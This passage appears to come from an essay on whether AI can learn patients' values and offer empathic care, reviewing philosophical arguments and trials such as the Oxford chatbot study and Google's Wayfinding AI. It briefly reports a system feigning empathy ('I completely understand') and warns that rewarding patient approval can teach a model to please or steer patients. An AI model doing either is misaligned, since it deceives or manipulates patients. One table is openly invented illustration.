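They have evidence for the first premise. Patients often start with a hint, such as mentioning with obvious anxiety that a headache kept coming back, and say more only if the doctor seems to notice. Patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations, and trust in the doctor is the best predictor of whether they do. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised with them were more active in seeking treatment and support. The evidence about hints matters most here, because a patient who holds back symptoms will probably also hold back what they value.

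But these findings are about what patients perceive, and Montemayor and colleagues accept that the benefits require the patient to feel empathised with. Researchers can test whether software makes patients feel this way. In the small study of ED GOAL-AI, patients felt nearly as well heard by the tablet as by their doctors.

The psychologist Anat Perry points out that people like an AI's empathic messages until they learn that an AI wrote them. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that such attitudes can change. They cite an experiment in which researchers led people to believe that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none, and those who believed it cared found it more empathic. The experiment supports this reply, but the researchers changed attitudes by telling people that software cared about them, which is the kind of deception that Montemayor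 and colleagues object to.

The second premise depends on what empathy means. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care usually defines it as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and that the objection "AI cannot feel" sets a higher standard. Montemayor and colleagues grant that AI may become quite good at recognising emotions, which they call cognitive empathy, but warn that psychopaths are good at it too. This is a sensible warning about steering, since an adviser that knows what frightens a patient can use it against her. But recognising emotions is also the part of empathy that a system most needs in order to learn what she values.

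It is also unclear whether the premise covers every possible AI. Montemayor and colleagues extend it to future conscious machines, which they say would lack the right social and emotional motivation, but they give little argument for this. *Why care resists coding*, a more recent and more cautious defence of a similar view, traces the problem to how "contemporary systems are typically built and deployed", which would make it a limit of present models. It mainly objects to AI that replaces carers.

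The third premise allows for an honest system. Montemayor and colleagues think it may be acceptable for patients who know they are talking to software to use something like a "smart journal" that helps them reflect on their feelings, as long as nobody calls it empathy. A program that asks the woman with the tumour what she would most hate to lose, and doesn't pretend to share her fear, is close to such a journal. ED GOAL-AI did pretend to empathise when it told crying patients "I completely understand", which the premise does not allow.

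So even if all three premises are true, they establish only that no AI can feel with a patient. An AI might still be able to learn her values and help her work out a plan. How much the limit matters depends on the job. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes an AI that assists with care from one that provides it, and gives therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness as areas where patients need to feel truly cared for. The bus driver has diabetes, a chronic illness, and may be negotiating its treatment for decades. A system could talk to him the evening before an appointment, but he should also have a doctor or nurse who knows him.

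Doctors don't always provide empathy either. *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025) describes a review of 15 studies in which researchers rated written replies without knowing whether they came from an AI or a health professional, and the AI's replies scored higher for empathy. Howick blames working conditions that have turned doctors "into robots", which is a limit of the setting. The raters were not the patients, though, and a single reply is much easier to get right than a conversation. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) uses conversations of several turns, but it has no doctors for comparison and relies on simulated scenarios, in which people have less at stake.

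AI could improve the setting or make it worse. For *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, Weir, Stroud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors at one American health system. Some hoped that AI would give them more time with patients. Others doubted that scripted sympathy would mean much to someone who knew it didn't come from a person. Montemayor and colleagues fear that health systems short of money will use "empathic" software as a reason to pay for fewer hours of human care. The outcome depends on budgets, and a well-designed AI conversation could make cuts to human care easier to justify.

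### Trust and blame

A second argument for a limit on any AI is that patients can depend on an AI but can't trust it. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, explains the difference with two cases. Stan, a burglar, relies on Jane to leave home at nine on Monday because he has noticed that she does so every week. Brendan has a painful chronic illness and trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years to help with it. On most philosophical accounts, Brendan's trust involves more than a prediction, because he expects his doctor to act out of goodwill, or because his interests matter to her, and he would be right to blame her if she didn't try. An AI has no motives, and it would make no sense to blame one for a fatal misdiagnosis. Hatherley worries that if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have to defer to it, and medicine will lose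 some of this trust.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes three objections. First, at least one account of trust covers machines, since it requires only a belief that the machine will do what people expect of it. Second, even if that account is wrong, the AI's reliability matters most, and complaining that it can't be trustworthy is like complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love its owner back. Third, Mainz denies that trust creates obligations by itself. In Mainz's example, a Jehovah's Witness will die without a transfusion from his daughter. He refuses it and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that it was an option. Mainz finds it implausible that this trust alone gives the doctor a moral duty to keep quiet.

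The point about reliability works well for diagnosis, where later tests can show who was right, but it is much weaker for decisions that depend on values. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* points out that nobody can check afterwards whether ending life support was the correct choice, so whoever decides has to live with the responsibility. When a patient can't check the advice, she has good reason to care whose interests the adviser serves.

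The patient could still be protected even if the machine has no goodwill towards her. The law could oblige the company to put her interests first, independent testers could check whether the system favours profitable treatments, and a doctor could be accountable for the plan. But these protections all come from outside the conversation, so good interaction design won't provide them.

Responsibility is harder to replace. According to the commentary, a language model "can in principle never" take on the responsibility for a value judgement about treatment. This seems right for any AI without agency, and it is a good reason not to leave such decisions to one. An AI can still learn what a patient values or propose changes to a plan, provided that the patient decides and a doctor is responsible for the medical side.

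The commentary anticipates this reply and argues that such human control would exist only on paper, because relatives would never feel free to overrule a system that had proved better than they were at predicting patients' wishes. The worry is serious when the patient is unconscious, but less so for the bus driver, who can say no. It also applies to doctors who have no time to go through the plans they approve, but their lack of time is a limit of the setting.

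Brendel asks instead whether people should want AI to make such decisions even if it can. If an AI estimates that a patient has less than a 5% chance of survival, that doesn't settle what to do. Brendel says people would see the figure differently for the victim of a violent assault than for someone who has been ill for years and says "I've had a wonderful life". Brendel would be "hard-pressed" to hand over such consequential decisions. This objection may well be right, but it doesn't limit what an AI can learn or negotiate.

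### Models that do better without people

The arguments so far do little to weaken the claim that nothing basic stands in the way. The best evidence that interaction is the weak point comes from a randomised study by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, 1,298 people in the UK took part. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios for the study, on conditions such as gallstones, anaemia and the common cold. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, for instance see a GP or call an ambulance. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine.

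| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people using the models did no better than the control group. Participants often didn't know what to tell the model, and they couldn't distinguish the good advice in its replies from the bad.

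Two people consulted GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room. The other left this out, and GPT-4o suggested a dark room and painkillers. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Lumley (2026), a statistician, sees "no barrier in principle" to software learning to ask such questions, but says it hasn't yet learned to.

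The result for naming conditions strongly supports the claim about interaction, since accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when people worked through the scenarios with the models instead of the models answering alone. The result for choosing an action, which is closer to choosing a treatment, does not. Of every 100 choices people made with the models, at least 56 were wrong, but about 44 would have been wrong even if the model had been given the full scenario and the person had followed its advice, so most of the errors are due to the models. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* supports this conclusion. It tested 16 versions of ChatGPT in 2025 on 45 complete written cases. The best version chose the right level of care 78% of the time, and newer versions were not better overall.

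The Oxford participants were also acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain may describe it better or be more persistent. The three models date from 2024. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since phased out its model from the study, and that the company says its current models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. They could still ask very few if the older model almost never asked any.

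No one seems to have published a replication with current models. A registered trial described by Syfrah comes close. It randomly assigns members of the public to DeepSeek or a search engine and compares them with the model alone and with doctors. Tests without real users have their own problems. OpenAI complained that a critical study of ChatGPT Health did not reflect how the product works, because the product is meant for conversations in which people add context (Advisory Board, 2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated a test of this kind with 17 scenarios, varying whether the model had to pick one of four letters or could answer freely. It attributes some of the measured failure to the format.

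Even people with medical knowledge have difficulty working with a model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and they were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis, but again doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. Doctors know which symptoms matter, so these results probably have more to do with how they use a model's answer than with what they leave out of the question.

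### How well models ask for what is missing

If patients don't know what to mention, the system has to ask. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tests this with 60 cases in which the facts come out over several turns. The models solved 26.7% on average and the physicians 48.3%. The paper attributes the gap to the models' tendency to stop asking too soon, citing a model that stopped after five turns and solved 25%. But that is almost the same as the average for all the models, so stopping early can't explain much of the gap. Asking the wrong questions or using the answers poorly may matter more.

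Developers can change how often a model asks questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) built a "Wayfinding AI" based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared it with the standard version. The standard model asked nothing in 90.1% of its first replies, while the Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7%.

In the team's first interviews, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered at once. In the next round, only one of ten people directly answered the system's questions. The system's answers had become long, its questions appeared in different places, and people skimmed past the questions or took them as something to think about. The team then put the questions in one column and the best answer so far in another.

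In the final study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both systems, in random order and without knowing which was which. They found the new system more helpful and better tailored to them, and its questions more relevant. But they had no clear preference about which to use in future, and the study measured their satisfaction without testing whether anyone made a better decision.

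The benefit may also be smaller for treatment choices. Conversations about the cause of a symptom were longer with the new system, at 5.0 turns against 3.3. Conversations about everything else, including treatment, were shorter, at 3.4 turns against 4.4, though this difference could be due to chance. Someone asking about a rash expects questions, but a patient asking about surgery may expect an answer and be surprised by questions about how she spends her weekends.

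### What counts as design

Whether all this supports the optimistic view depends on what "design" means. It can mean just the design of the conversation, including the questions, the layout and the handovers to a doctor, or it can mean everything the makers decide, including how they train the model. The claim that no basic constraint exists is about every AI that anyone could build, so it requires the broader meaning. But the claim that interaction design is what's missing requires the narrower one, because if "design" includes training, every failure can count as bad design and the claim means little more than that nobody has succeeded yet.

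Sayres and colleagues trained the Wayfinding AI with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want. They also gave it new prompts and a new layout, and did not test the effects separately. They cite earlier work in which simply telling models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse. Prompts have also done little to make models more responsive to patients' values, and when models were told to put the child's care first, most of their failures under pressure remained.

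Training a model to work with patients' values is harder than training it to ask about symptoms. Developers can reward questions that lead to the correct diagnosis, but there is no agreed measure of whether advice fits a patient's values, and rewarding the patient's approval can teach the model to please or steer her. Nothing suggests that every possible AI would have this problem, so it is a limit of present models, but it is an unsolved research problem that improving the conversation won't fix.

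The Oxford study could identify interaction as the problem because the models named conditions so well when given the full scenario. No comparable result exists for values. In tests that gave models a patient's wishes directly, the advice changed only modestly, and those tests could not show how much it should have changed. A system could therefore interview the widower perfectly and still recommend the wrong kind of dialysis.

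A trial could find out. In one group, the system would interview patients and recommend a treatment. In another, a trained interviewer would write an account of each patient's values for the same model to use. In a third, a doctor would make a recommendation from an account of the same kind. Judges who didn't know where the advice came from would then decide, with the patients, whether it fitted. Here are some invented results:

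| Model interviews the patient | Model uses the interviewer's account | Doctor uses the interviewer's account | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% fit | 85% fit | 85% fit | The system's interview |
| 50% fit | 52% fit | 85% fit | How the model uses what it knows |
| 50% fit | 52% fit | 53% fit | The accounts, or a choice that is hard for any adviser |

The result in the first row would support the claim about interaction, and the result in the second would be strong evidence against it. If the second result persisted through several generations of models and training methods, the claim that there is no basic obstacle would start to look doubtful too.

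This trial would not detect limits imposed by the clinical setting, because advice can fit a patient's values even when nobody can act on it. If the clinic has no nurse to train the widower's daughter, he will probably go to the hospital three times a week, however well the system has identified his values.
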